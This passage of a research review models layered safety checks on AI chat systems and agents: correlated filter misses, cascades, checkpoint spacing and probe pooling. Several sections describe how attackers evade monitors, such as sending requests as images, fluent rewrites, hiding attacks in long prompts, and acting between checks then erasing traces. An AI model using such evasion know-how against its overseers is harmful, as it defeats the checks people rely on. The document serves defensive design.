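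| Correlation r | Missed by both | Escapes with both checks | Input check worth adding above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 4 | 8,400 |
| 1/6 | 4% | 6 | 11,200 |
| 1/3 | 6% | 8 | 16,700 |
| 1/2 | 8% | 10 | 33,500 |
| 2/3 | 10% | 12 | Never |

In the last row, the input check misses every harmful request whose response gets past the output check. The two checks together then have 12 escapes, the same as the output check alone. The input check saves a little generation, but the operator pays for its compute and for 2,000 more false blocks. If the input check also misses every harmful request that the cascade misses, it doesn't reduce the cascade's escapes either. The output check alone is then the cheapest layout when H is above about 18,500.

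Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured such overlaps on 560 agent actions that a check should have blocked. The checks were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The rules missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one of these judges, about as many as if their misses were independent.

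Yang also compared each correlation with the maximum that the two miss rates allow. When an escalation to a human counted as a miss, the median was 50% of the maximum for pairs of judges and 2% for the rules paired with a judge. At 50% of the maximum, the chat system with both checks would have eight escapes instead of four. Judges from different companies were not clearly more independent than judges from the same company.

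A check is not necessarily worth adding just because it works differently from the others. Yang's rules had a 53% miss rate on a set of actions that mostly involved cloud computing and software infrastructure. A check's own accuracy is also a poor guide to what it adds. An extra pack of rules cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

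Checks can have correlated misses even if they have nothing in common, because some harmful items are harder to catch than others. Suppose two checks each miss 5% of easy items and 30% of hard ones, and a fifth of the items are hard. Each check misses 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, both checks miss the same item 2% of the time, twice the 1% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

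Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found a strong effect of this kind. They tested seven safeguards on a weakly protected model, Vicuna-7B, by attacking it with 100 harmful requests. They also ran the same attack repeatedly with no safeguard. Requests that succeeded in one unprotected run tended to succeed in another, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that. Among the pairs that did not include the strongest safeguard, differences in difficulty between requests accounted for 71% of the correlation. An operator therefore can't treat r as a fixed property of two checks, because it also depends on the traffic.

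The joint-miss formula also requires both checks to evaluate the same item. In a real pipeline, one safeguard may change the input to the next. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards combined, 57% of attacks succeeded, compared with an estimate of 47% from separate attacks on each safeguard. The best single safeguard let through 65%. They also tested four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

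Overlap between checks can save money when their false alarms coincide. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves that when errors are positively associated, they are more likely to all happen together than if they were independent, but at least one is less likely to happen. When either of two checks can block a request, an escape requires both to miss, but a false block requires only one false alarm, so overlapping false alarms lead to fewer false blocks. In the example, complete overlap would reduce false blocks from 3,000 to 2,000 when both checks are used.

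In a cascade, by contrast, it helps if the probe and the output check miss the same harmful responses, because a response escapes if either stage misses it. If the probe missed only responses that the output check would also miss, the cascade would have 12 escapes instead of 17.4. The cascade blocks a harmless item only if both stages flag it. If their false alarms were independent, it would block only 0.005% of harmless traffic. The example uses 0.05% to allow for overlapping false alarms.

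A test in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) shows how little a second check can add. Jev, a model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, checked requests to a small language model. It blocked requests that scored 0.9 or more, and for scores from 0.3 up to 0.9 it also checked the response. With this second check, the system answered 40 of 720 harmful requests instead of 47, but left 10 of 250 harmless requests unanswered instead of 4.

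At these rates, in a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, the second check would prevent about 10 harmful answers and cause about 24,000 false blocks. With F at 10, it would be worth using only if H were above about 25,000, even before counting the cost of the checks. This estimate is probably much too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, since the harmless requests in the test came from a set written to look harmful.

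### The model's own refusals

The model's refusals can overlap with a filter in the same way. In the example, the model acts as a check that misses 10% of harmful requests, and the input check misses 20%. The joint-miss formula again gives 20 + 120r requests that get past both, out of 1,000 harmful ones. If r is zero, 20 get through, and the 20 harmful responses to harmless requests bring the total to 40 escapes. The total rises to 80 if r is one third and to 120 if r is two thirds. With no input check the total would also be 120, because the model would have refused all 800 harmful requests that the check blocked.

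Some overlap seems likely, since both the filter and the model can easily recognise a bluntly worded request. The overlap matters less for an output check, which can be tested directly on the harmful responses the model produces.

In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested filters together with the models behind them. WildGuard, a filter that reads text, blocked all 100 harmful requests to the model Qwen3-VL-8B, but only three of those requests had succeeded without a filter, so it prevented just three harmful responses. A filter's value can also vary greatly between models. When the researchers put harmful requests inside images and used a filter that can read images, the filter reduced the share of successful attacks from 6% to zero with Qwen3-VL-8B and from 60% to 2% with the model Pixtral-12B.

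The researchers also measured the share of a system's refusals that came from the filter. When they sent encoded attacks as text, WildGuard accounted for 41% to 45% of refusals and the model for the rest. WildGuard's share was zero when they put the requests in images, which it can't read, and 99% when they let it read the original request behind the encoded attack. A real filter would never have access to that original request.

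These shares do not show how much harm the filter prevents, because the model might have refused some of the blocked requests itself. To measure that harm, the operator has to run the blocked requests through the model without delivering the answers, and count how many of the answers are harmful.

### Why cascades suit a limited budget

Opening every shipping container would cost too much, so inspectors use cheaper tests to decide which ones to open. In *Optimal sequential inspection policies*, Boros, Goldberg and colleagues (2010) represent an inspection plan as a tree in which each test result leads to another test, to releasing the container or to opening it. They look for the plan that detects the largest share of dangerous containers for a given budget.

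Suppose a test result occurs for a share b of dangerous containers and a share g of harmless ones. Boros and colleagues show that, after testing, inspectors should open the containers with the highest ratio b/g first and continue down the list until the money runs out. This works because almost all containers are harmless, so the cost of opening all the containers with a given result depends almost entirely on g, while the number of dangerous ones among them depends on b.

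The same reasoning explains why the cascade does so well in the chat example. The probe flags 95% of harmful responses and about 5% of harmless ones, a ratio of 19. For the responses it doesn't flag, the ratio is about 1/19. Running the output check on the 50,000 flagged responses uses 5,000 units and catches 102.6 harmful ones. Running it on the other 950,000 would use 95,000 units and catch only 5.4 more. The check therefore catches about 360 times as many harmful responses per unit when used on flagged responses as when used on unflagged ones.

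Finding the best plan gets harder as the number of tests grows. Four tests with two possible results each already allow more than a billion trees. *A large-scale linear programming model for finding optimal container inspection strategies* (Boros, Fedzhora and colleagues, 2009) described a method that avoids comparing them all, but with four sensors and seven possible results for each, it took more than half an hour to find the best plan for a single target. The 2010 method took about four seconds to find the best plan for every budget. For four hypothetical sensors, it found a plan that would catch 81.5% of dangerous containers for about $12 per container, compared with $60 to open every one. The method is fast partly because it assumes that different tests have independent errors. If the tests tend to miss the same containers, its plans could look better than they are.

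When the budget is too small for even the most cost-effective plan, *Deceptive Detection* (Kantor and Boros) recommends using that plan on only some of the cases. An operator with 5,000 units to spend could run the cascade on a random half of the traffic, which would prevent about 51 escapes. The operator may also have to limit how long users wait. This is the equivalent of port congestion, which is a constraint along with cost in the 11-layer inspection system modeled in *Preventing the Importation of Illicit Nuclear Materials in Shipping Containers* (Wein, Wilkins and colleagues, 2006).

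US customs uses a kind of cascade, according to *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas*, from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Customs scans every incoming container for radiation, but takes X-ray or gamma-ray images of only the roughly 5% of sea containers it considers high-risk. It then opens the ones that look suspicious in the images. CBO estimates that imaging this 5% costs about $1.3 billion over ten years, and that imaging every container at US ports would cost another $4 billion to $8 billion.

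*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) proposes a cascade of text-matching rules, then a small classifier on an ordinary processor, then a larger model on a graphics processor. Anthropic also uses a cascade in its newer classifiers.

### When nobody can price the harm

For very rare but serious harms, the cost model may give an answer that few people would trust. In *Is Screening Cargo Containers for Smuggled Nuclear Threats Worthwhile?*, Merrick and McLay (2010) assume that an attack with radioactive material would cost $40 billion. They estimate that one container in two billion contains such material and that half the undetected shipments would lead to an attack. The expected loss is therefore $10 per container.

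Radiation screening costs $6 per container and raises an alarm for 2.5% of them. Inspecting a container after an alarm costs $600. Screening every container and inspecting after every alarm would therefore cost about $21 per container. Screening detects 80% of threats and inspection finds 90% of those, so together they would prevent only about $7 of the expected loss per container. In their basic analysis, Merrick and McLay conclude that customs should not screen at all, mainly because there are so many false alarms.

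This conclusion could easily be wrong. Screening would pay for itself if threats were about three times as common as they assume, and they think the rate could plausibly be up to ten times as high. They also think an attack could plausibly cost $100 billion, which would nearly make screening pay for itself even at the assumed threat rate.

If the operator of a chat system can't estimate H, it can set a limit on escapes and choose the cheapest layout that meets it. In the example, the cheapest layout is the cascade for a limit of 20 escapes per million requests, the input check plus the cascade for a limit of 6, and both full checks for a limit of 5. None of the six layouts meets a limit of 3.

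A limit on escapes still implies a cost for each escape prevented. Lowering the limit from 17.4 to 5.8 escapes costs the operator about 5,800 units per escape prevented. Calculating this cost can show whether the limit is reasonable. It may also show that an operator spends far more to prevent an escape in one product than in another where the harm would be just as bad.

A limit on escapes can also make it best to check only some of the traffic, whereas the rule for factories is to check all or none. Suppose the limit is 10 escapes. The cascade alone lets through more than 10, and adding the input check on all traffic prevents more escapes than necessary. If the operator runs the cascade on everything and the input check on a random 64% of requests, it can expect 10 escapes. This costs about 52,800 units instead of 77,200.

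These limits apply to the expected number of escapes, and the actual number will vary. With both full checks and four expected escapes, the chance of no escapes is about 2%. If even one escape would be a disaster, the limit on the expected number has to be far below one. When H is that large, the costs of compute and false blocks matter much less than the miss rates and the correlation between them, and a small error in estimating r could matter more than the whole cost of a check.

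### When attackers respond

So far, every layout has received 1,000 harmful requests. In reality, some attackers will give up when checks get stricter, while others will try again or go elsewhere. Merrick and McLay model attackers giving up by lowering the probability of a threat when customs screens containers.

In the chat example, one harmful request in 10 succeeds when there are no checks. The cascade lowers this to one in 69, the input check plus the cascade to one in 345, and both full checks to one in 500. If success is worth as much to each attacker as the effort of 200 attempts, attackers will keep trying against the cascade but give up if the operator adds the input check. In that case, adding the check prevents 14.5 escapes instead of 11.6, so it is worth its cost once H is above about 4,600 instead of 5,800.

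Other attackers may keep trying until they succeed. If 100 people do this, there will eventually be 100 escapes under any layout, unless the operator closes their accounts first. Stricter checks still help because they give the operator more failed attempts to notice. *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* finds that inspecting only some containers could be enough to deter smugglers if the government can credibly threaten severe retaliation, but that otherwise it would probably have to inspect all of them. A chat operator can retaliate by closing an account, but this is a weak threat if the attacker can easily open another.

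Attackers can also choose a route with fewer checks. CBO notes that if the US inspected more sea containers, smugglers might use trucks, tunnels, private yachts or aircraft. A chat user can switch to images if the filter reads only text, as in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. The average miss rate over text and images is then a poor predictor of how many attacks will succeed, because attackers can send all their requests as images.

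*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo et al., 2026) proposes using Stackelberg security games for problems like this in AI oversight. In these games, a defender commits to a plan for using limited resources, and an attacker then observes the plan and chooses a target. Security agencies have used such models to schedule air marshals and airport patrols.

Suppose a chat system gets equal traffic on two topics. An escape does 4 units of harm on the first topic and 1 on the second. The operator has a perfect check but can run it on only half of all requests. If the operator checks every request on the first topic, an attacker will choose the second and do 1 unit of harm. The operator does better to check a random 80% of requests on the first topic and 20% on the second. An attacker can then expect to do only 0.8 units of harm on either topic.

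The operator has to choose which requests to check unpredictably. If the operator used the 64% plan from the previous example but ran the input check only during the day, attackers could wait until night. Kim and colleagues recommend random or varied audits for this reason, but they have not tested their proposals on an AI system. They also note that it is hard to estimate how much harm each kind of attack would do.

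Finally, attackers can change the miss rates by writing their requests differently. One filter that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested looks for text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It blocked every attack that ended in machine-generated gibberish, but none of the 100 attacks written in fluent sentences. Their strongest safeguard, a separate model that classifies requests and responses, let 3% of attacks succeed under one attack method and 19% under another, although the second method used a thirtieth as much searching.

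## Models of checks along a chain of AI steps

The chat system in the last section gives one response to each request. An agent may take a hundred steps to finish a task, and each step builds on the one before, so a mistake at step 3 can spoil everything after it. Several papers from 2026 have modeled checks in such chains, mostly for ordinary mistakes such as a wrong calculation or a false claim. Their formulas apply to harmful content only if it passes from step to step the way these mistakes do.

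### How errors build up

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, describe a chain where every step can go wrong in two ways. It can make a new mistake, with probability g, or it can inherit a mistake from its input. A check examines each input before the step begins and catches a share c of the corrupted ones. If xₜ is the probability that the output of step t is corrupted, then

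xₜ₊₁ = g + (1 − g)(1 − c)xₜ

The first term is the chance of a new mistake. The second is the chance that the step makes no new mistake but inherits one that the check missed. In a long chain x settles at a constant value, which we find by setting xₜ₊₁ equal to xₜ:

x = g / (g + c − gc)

The table shows the share of corrupted outputs when g is 0.1 and the first input is clean.

| Steps | No check | Check catches 20% | Check catches 60% |
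|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| 25 | 92.8% | 35.7% | 15.6% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 35.7% | 15.6% |

Without checks, a long enough chain almost always ends in a corrupted output. Even a weak check at every step makes the corruption rate level off as the chain gets longer.

Even a perfect check leaves a corruption rate of g, because it examines the input to a step, and the step can then introduce a new error. In factory terms, this line has no final inspection. Adding a check after the last step that also catches 60% of corrupted items lowers the rate from 15.6% to about 6%.

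The formula gives odds of corruption of g/[c(1 − g)] in a long chain, so halving the error rate g helps about as much as doubling the catch rate c. Starting from g = 0.1 and c = 0.2, halving g lowers the corruption rate from 35.7% to 20.8%, and doubling c lowers it to 21.7%.

Anand and Singh also give a rule for when to buy a stronger check. If a corrupted output costs H, raising the catch rate from c₁ to c₂ at one step is worthwhile when the extra cost of the check is at most

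H(1 − g)x(c₂ − c₁)

Here x is the share of inputs that arrive corrupted. Suppose H is 10 and the current checks catch 20%. A check that catches 60% is worth up to 1.29 more at a single step. But this one-step rule treats x as fixed. If the operator installs the stronger check at every step, x falls too. The corruption rate drops from 35.7% to 15.6%, which is worth 2.01 per step. An operator who uses the one-step rule to judge an upgrade of the whole chain could therefore reject a worthwhile upgrade.

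### Checks that stop working without warning

A coding agent often checks its work by running tests. If the program that runs the tests breaks and reports success for everything, the check costs as much as before but catches very little. The second half of Anand and Singh's paper deals with this problem. The operator can choose a cheap check that sometimes degrades, more expensive checks that don't, or no check. Nobody can see directly whether the cheap check has degraded, but a warning signal appears more often when it has.

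In one of their settings, the cheap check switches between healthy and degraded with a probability of 3% per step. When degraded, it catches only a fifth of what it normally would. The warning appears in 90% of steps when the check is degraded and 2% when it is healthy. Suppose the operator starts out certain that the check is healthy. One step later, there is a 3% chance that it has degraded. If a warning appears, Bayes' rule raises this to

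(0.03 × 0.9) / (0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.02) = 58%

The best policy in this setting is to stop using the lightweight check when the probability passes about 35%, which takes only one warning. If the next step produces no warning, the probability falls to about 12% and the operator should go back to the lightweight check.

The policy has this simple one-threshold form if the steps make mistakes equally often in both conditions. When Anand and Singh also let the steps get worse, 9 of 500 randomly chosen settings needed a more complicated policy. Above the threshold, the operator's best choice depends on prices. If reliable checks cost too much, the best response to a broken check is to run no check.

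The proof also assumes that the choice of check affects neither later errors nor later warnings, so the operator only has to minimise the cost of the current step. This assumption fits badly with the first half of the paper, where catching a mistake at one step keeps it out of later inputs. In a real chain, a reliable check would probably be worth more than this policy implies.

In a simulation, the policy left 13.7% of outputs corrupted, compared with 18.3% for the best fixed mix of checks at the same average cost. It gained nothing when the warnings carried no information, or when the cheap check remained the best choice after degrading. These tests are all synthetic and use the same equations as the proofs, so they can reveal mistakes in the algebra or code but can't show that real agents behave this way. The study also included nine calls to hosted language models, but these involved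 neither a chain of agents nor a degraded tool.

### Checkpoints and rollback

Anand and Singh's checks remove a mistake as soon as they catch it. Often, though, the only remedy is to go back and try again. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, calculate how often to check in that case. An agent has to complete n steps, and each goes wrong with probability e. A check runs after every k steps and uses as many resources as v steps. If anything is wrong, the agent discards the work since the last checkpoint and starts again from there.

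One attempt at a segment costs k + v and succeeds with probability (1 − e)ᵏ, so the agent needs an average of 1/(1 − e)ᵏ attempts. There are n/k segments, which gives an expected total cost of

(n/k)(k + v)(1 − e)⁻ᵏ

For 100 steps with a 2% error rate, and a check that costs as much as one step:

| Steps between checks | Segments correct at the first attempt | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 204 |
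| 5 | 90% | 133 |
| 10 | 82% | 135 |
| 20 | 67% | 157 |
| 100 | 13% | 762 |

Checking every step doubles the work of the task. With a single check at the end, the agent runs the entire task about 7.5 times on average. Between these extremes, the exact interval matters little, and checking every 5 steps takes almost the same amount of work as checking every 10.

The best interval is

k = ½[√(v² + 4v/β) − v], where β = −ln(1 − e)

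The best interval between checks is about 6.5 steps in the example. When checks take little work and errors are rare, it is close to √(v/e), so a check that takes four times as much work should run about half as often. Computer engineers have long used a similar rule, J. W. Young's, to decide how often a machine should save its work in case it crashes. Young's interval is longer by a factor of √2 because a crash interrupts a segment halfway through on average, whereas here the agent finishes the segment before a check can detect the error.

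The square-root rule requires each check to have some fixed overhead. If the work of checking is purely proportional to the number of steps read, checking less often doesn't reduce that work and wastes more steps when a segment fails, so the agent should check after every step.

Zhao and colleagues tested the law on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 calculations. The model got about 4.9% of steps wrong, and 51 of 100 chains ended correctly without checks. When each check was counted as 1, 4 or 16 model calls, the law predicted that, of the intervals tried, checking every 4, 8 or 16 steps, respectively, would require the fewest calls. The measurements agreed. In a separate comparison of methods, a rule fixed in advance set the interval at four steps. On 100 new chains, this method failed once, and it used an average of 25.2 model calls, which matched the forecast.

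These tests favoured the law in one respect, because the check was a program that could calculate the right answer for each segment. Few real tasks have such a check. The formula also assumes independent errors, which did not hold because error rates varied sharply along a chain. This may not matter much, because Zhao and colleagues prove that if the chance of an error at each step always stays between two limits, whatever happened before, the expected cost stays between the costs that the formula gives for those limits.

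The size of a step can also vary. In another experiment, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 linked mathematics problems. When the model solved a whole chain in one call, it got 65 of 70 final answers right. When it solved one problem at a time with a check on each, it got all 70 right but used about two and a half times as much input text. With a single call, there is no point partway through where a check could stop the model and send it back.

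### When the check makes mistakes

With a perfect check, the agent always ends up with a correct result, and the only question is what it costs. Real checks miss some errors and reject some correct work. Zhao and colleagues give formulas for this too. Suppose an attempt is wrong with probability e, the check has a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate f, and the agent accepts the attempt only if t separate checks all pass it. The odds that an accepted attempt is wrong are

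[e/(1 − e)] × [m/(1 − f)]ᵗ

We can apply this to the 100-step task, using checks with a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. If each check covers five steps, we replace e with the chance that at least one of the five is wrong.

| Plan | Expected cost | Chance that the final result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100 | 87% |
| One check after every step | 214 | 19% |
| One check after every 5 steps | 138 | 20% |
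| Two checks after every step | 339 | 2.2% |
| Two checks after every 5 steps | 171 | 2.3% |

Spacing greatly changes the cost but hardly affects how many errors escape, because each error has about a 10% chance of passing the first check that covers it, whatever the spacing. An operator who wants fewer escapes should therefore spend on better checks or a second check, and use spacing to save money. This assumes that the check is as accurate on five steps as on one, which is probably too optimistic for long or complicated steps.

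The last two rows also assume that the second check's misses are independent of the first's, but as the previous section explained, checks often miss the same errors. Zhao and colleagues found that their verifier's errors depended on which answer it was judging. If a check passes some wrong answers every time, repeating it won't catch them and will only add false alarms. False alarms matter more in longer chains, because the agent needs more checks per step to keep the whole chain reliable, and each check may reject correct work.

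Combining two kinds of check can be cheaper than using either alone. Zhao and colleagues consider a 1,020-step chain with a 5% error rate. A cheap, slightly unreliable check covers single steps, and a perfect check that costs ten times as much covers segments. Rollback with only the perfect check costs 1.81 per step. Running only the cheap check, twice per step, costs 1.63 but leaves a small chance of error. The best plan runs the cheap check once per step and the perfect one every 51 steps, which costs 1.41 and ensures that the final result is correct. This resembles a cascade, except that the expensive check examines everything the cheap one has passed.

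### Asking a person to confirm

For many agents, the most burdensome check is asking a person to stop other work and read what the agent has done. The checkpoint law can help decide when to ask. The time this takes the person usually has a fixed part, v, for switching attention, and a part that grows by r with each step to read. Zhao and colleagues show that the formula for the best interval still works with v/(1 + r) in place of v. With a 2% error rate and a fixed part as long as four of the agent's steps, the agent should ask about every 12 steps if reading takes no time, and about every 10 if reading a step takes half as long as performing it.

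Steps in real tasks differ, however, and even spacing may then be wasteful. The planner can handle this with the same method of working through a line that factories use. Let F(j) be the lowest expected time needed to get the first j steps done and confirmed. Then F(0) = 0 and

F(j) = the minimum, over all earlier points i, of F(i) + (W + v)/P

W is the time the steps between i and j take, P is the probability that all of those steps are right, and v is the time a confirmation takes.

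Suppose an agent spends one minute deciding what the user wants, and gets this wrong 30% of the time. It then carries out four steps, each of which takes five minutes and goes wrong 2% of the time. A confirmation takes two minutes. These figures are invented.

| When the person confirms | Expected minutes |
|---|---|
| Only at the end | 35.6 |
| After every step | 32.9 |
| After step 2 and at the end | 29.7 |
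| After step 1 and at the end | 28.1 |

Under the best plan, the user confirms the agent's interpretation of the request, and the agent then works without interruption until the end. If the first step were as reliable as the others, a single confirmation at the end would be best, at 25.4 minutes.

The calculation assumes that the person notices every error and that the agent then redoes the whole segment. If the person can identify the first wrong step, the agent loses only about half a segment per error, as in Young's rule, and can wait about 1.4 times as long between confirmations. Someone who approves almost everything without reading has a high miss rate, and the table in the previous subsection shows how quickly missed errors accumulate over a long task.

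Rollback also works only if the agent can undo its work. If step 3 sends a payment, a confirmation after step 4 comes too late. The planner can handle this by considering only plans that put a confirmation immediately before every irreversible step, and choosing the best of those.

### Tracing a fault to an early step

Developers can also use checks to find out where a chain goes wrong. A developer may know only whether an agent's final answers were right, but want to know whether its third step is usually sound. Emadi shows why this becomes very hard in long chains.

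Suppose the work is either sound or flawed after each step, and each later step has a 5% chance of changing it from one to the other. Runs that are sound after the third step will succeed more often than runs that are flawed at that point, but the difference shrinks as later steps repair some flaws and introduce others. Emadi measures this difference with the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart. In this example, each step preserves a share η = (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 81% of the divergence. After 20 such steps, only 1.5% is left, and the developer needs about 68 times as many runs to detect the difference.

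With N finished runs and an initial divergence D, the developer can evaluate only steps within a distance of roughly

ln(ND) / ln(1/η)

from the final outcome. Emadi calls this the critical horizon. For a semiconductor line with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers and D = 0.2, the horizon is 47 stages if each stage preserves 85% of the signal, so the final test can't reveal faults in the earliest stages. If each stage preserves 90%, the horizon is 72 stages and the final test is enough. More data helps only slowly. At 90%, doubling the number of runs extends the horizon by fewer than seven steps.

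Running a model many times from the same intermediate point helps even less, because the runs tend to make the same mistakes. On a set of school mathematics problems, Emadi found a correlation of about 0.49 between such runs, so 16 runs gave only as much information as 2.2 independent runs.

An intermediate check makes a step easier to evaluate by providing evidence closer to it. The step furthest from the next check is the hardest to evaluate, so if every step loses the same share of the signal, the developer should space the checks evenly to keep the longest gap as short as possible. If some steps lose more than others, the best method is to start at the beginning and put each check as far along as the available data allow. In Emadi's example of a customer's path through 50 contacts with a company, the early contacts lose much more of the signal than the later ones, and this method puts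 the only intermediate check after contact 16.

Emadi compared schedules for placing three checks in a 20-step chain. Even spacing, after steps 5, 10 and 15, gave a worst-case error of 0.41, compared with 0.69 for a random schedule and 0.77 for checks placed close together near either end. The error with even spacing was 40% to 47% lower than with the other schedules. But these errors all equal 1 − 0.9ᴸ, where L is the longest gap and 0.9 is the share of the signal that each step preserves, so they illustrate the theorem and are not independent evidence for it.

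None of this measures how many errors escape. A perfect final check would stop every wrong answer, even if nobody could tell which step caused it. A check that only records the state of the work after step 10 would help a developer trace faults but would not stop any errors.

### Groups of agents and late corrections

Under the checkpoint law, the agent waits for the result of each check. In a group of agents that exchange messages, the others may keep working while a verifier looks up evidence, so its correction is based on what they believed several rounds earlier. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models this delay using control theory. Each agent's belief is a number. In every round, it moves towards its neighbours' beliefs, and a correction pulls it towards the truth in proportion to how wrong it was when the verifier checked it.

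If we ignore the neighbours, the error after each round is the current error minus β times the error from δ rounds ago, where β is the strength of the correction and δ is the delay. If the error has been 1 for some time, β is 0.8 and the delay is two rounds, the error over the next four rounds is 0.2, −0.6, −1.4 and −1.56, because the agent keeps correcting for the old error after it has passed the true value. Four rounds later the error is above 2, and the swings keep growing.

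In this simple case, the corrections work only if β is less than 2 sin[π/(4δ + 2)]. That limit is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.62 for two rounds and 0.28 for five, so a slower verifier has to make smaller corrections. Strong neighbours can raise the limit if their messages arrive immediately, but late messages lower it.

Itkin also asks which agents should have access to verified evidence when the operator can use only a few such correctors. The greedy method chooses the agent that helps most, then the one that adds most to the first, and so on. Itkin proves that this achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible improvement. The proof relies on diminishing returns: adding a corrector never helps more when others are already in place.

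In an example with three groups of five agents, choosing eight correctors greedily lowered Itkin's score from 9.1 to 2.3. Choosing them at random lowered it to 2.5 on average, and choosing the agents with the most connections lowered it only to 2.9. Well-connected agents are probably poor choices here because they are close to one another.

The guarantee applies only to this score, which measures how far beliefs would drift under continual random disturbances if corrections arrived immediately. The guarantee does not cover the average squared error when the disturbances stay fixed. Itkin gives a six-agent example where the placement with the better score has the larger squared error. The method also does not account for delay, so the operator has to check separately that the chosen arrangement is stable.

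This instability is proven for the equations and is a plausible risk for real agents, but there is little evidence of it in language models. In experiments where an outside program calculated the corrections, errors varied more with a longer delay in five of six models, but Itkin describes this analysis as exploratory. In a later study of 400 factual questions, the agents declined to answer so often that the results could not show whether delay made their errors vary more or less.

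### Why the models recommend different things

These models lead to different placements mostly because they use different definitions of the best plan. The table shows how much this matters for a 20-step chain with a 2% error rate and three checks. The escape figures assume that each check independently catches 60% of errors and repairs them, as in Anand and Singh's model. The cost figures assume perfect checks and rollback, as in Zhao and colleagues' model, with each check costing as much as one step. The last column gives the longest distance from a step to the next evidence about it, which Emadi minimises.

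| Checks after steps | Wrong results that escape | Cost of a correct result | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 and 20 | 2.1% | 34.5 | 20 |
| 7, 14 and 20 | 7.1% | 26.3 | 7 |
| 5, 10 and 15 | 14.8% | No guarantee of a correct result | 5 |

Each of the three layouts is best in one column. Putting all the checks at the end stops the most errors, because every error then goes through every check. Even if all three final checks missed exactly the same errors, 13.3% of results would be wrong and escape, still less than with the evenly spaced layout. That layout has no check on the last five steps. Emadi can leave them unchecked because the developer eventually learns whether the final answer was right, but by then a harmful answer may have reached the user.

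The confirmation model would move checks away from all these positions if one step were much less reliable than the others. Itkin's greedy method chooses among agents instead of steps. The stability limit adds a condition that the other models don't need, because their agents wait for each check to finish.

For safety checks, the first column usually matters most, provided that the harm happens only when the chain ends. If an agent can do damage at step 8, a check after step 20 cannot prevent it, so the chain effectively ends at step 8 for that harm. All of these models treat errors as accidents. An attacker who knew that checks came after steps 7, 14 and 20 could try to complete a harmful action at step 8 and remove the traces before step 14.

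## Measured error rates and costs at each point

The models in the last three sections take a check's miss rate, false-alarm rate and cost as given. Since 2025, several research groups have measured these quantities, mostly for checks on requests and less often for checks on finished responses.

### How a probe scores a prompt

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind researchers tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. The researchers tested their probes only on prompts, so the results apply to input checks, even though the probes read the model's activations.

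Each probe takes the activations from a layer halfway through the model, one list of numbers per token. A small neural network condenses each list, and the probe turns the result into a score for that token. A pooling rule combines the token scores into one score for the prompt. If that score is above a threshold, the check flags the prompt.

The simplest pooling rule is averaging. Suppose tokens in a harmful passage score 5 and all other tokens score −1. If half of a 200-token prompt is harmful, the average is 2. If the same 100 harmful tokens are in a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.999, and the prompt looks harmless. The researchers trained most of their probes only on short prompts, where this problem hardly arises. Their averaging probe missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts full of code.

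An attention probe learns which tokens matter and gives them more weight in the average. However, the small weights on hundreds of thousands of other tokens can still add up to more than the large weights on a few. The probe missed 88% of the long attacks.

Using only the highest token score creates the opposite problem, because every extra token is another chance for an accidental high score. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

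The probe that the researchers selected for further tests is a compromise. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, calculates a weighted average in each window, and keeps the highest one. For the window that ends at token t, the average is

v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ

where vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is its learned weight. With equal weights, a single stray token that scores 5 among nine that score −1 gives an average of −0.4, while ten harmful tokens in a row give 5. This probe missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but it made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the chips' memory.

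The table compares four probes with two language models that the researchers instructed to act as classifiers. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | False alarms, harmless security questions | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Missed disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
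| Averaging probe | 1.1 | 0.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Highest-score probe | 1.9 | 44.0 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.7 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 33.9 |

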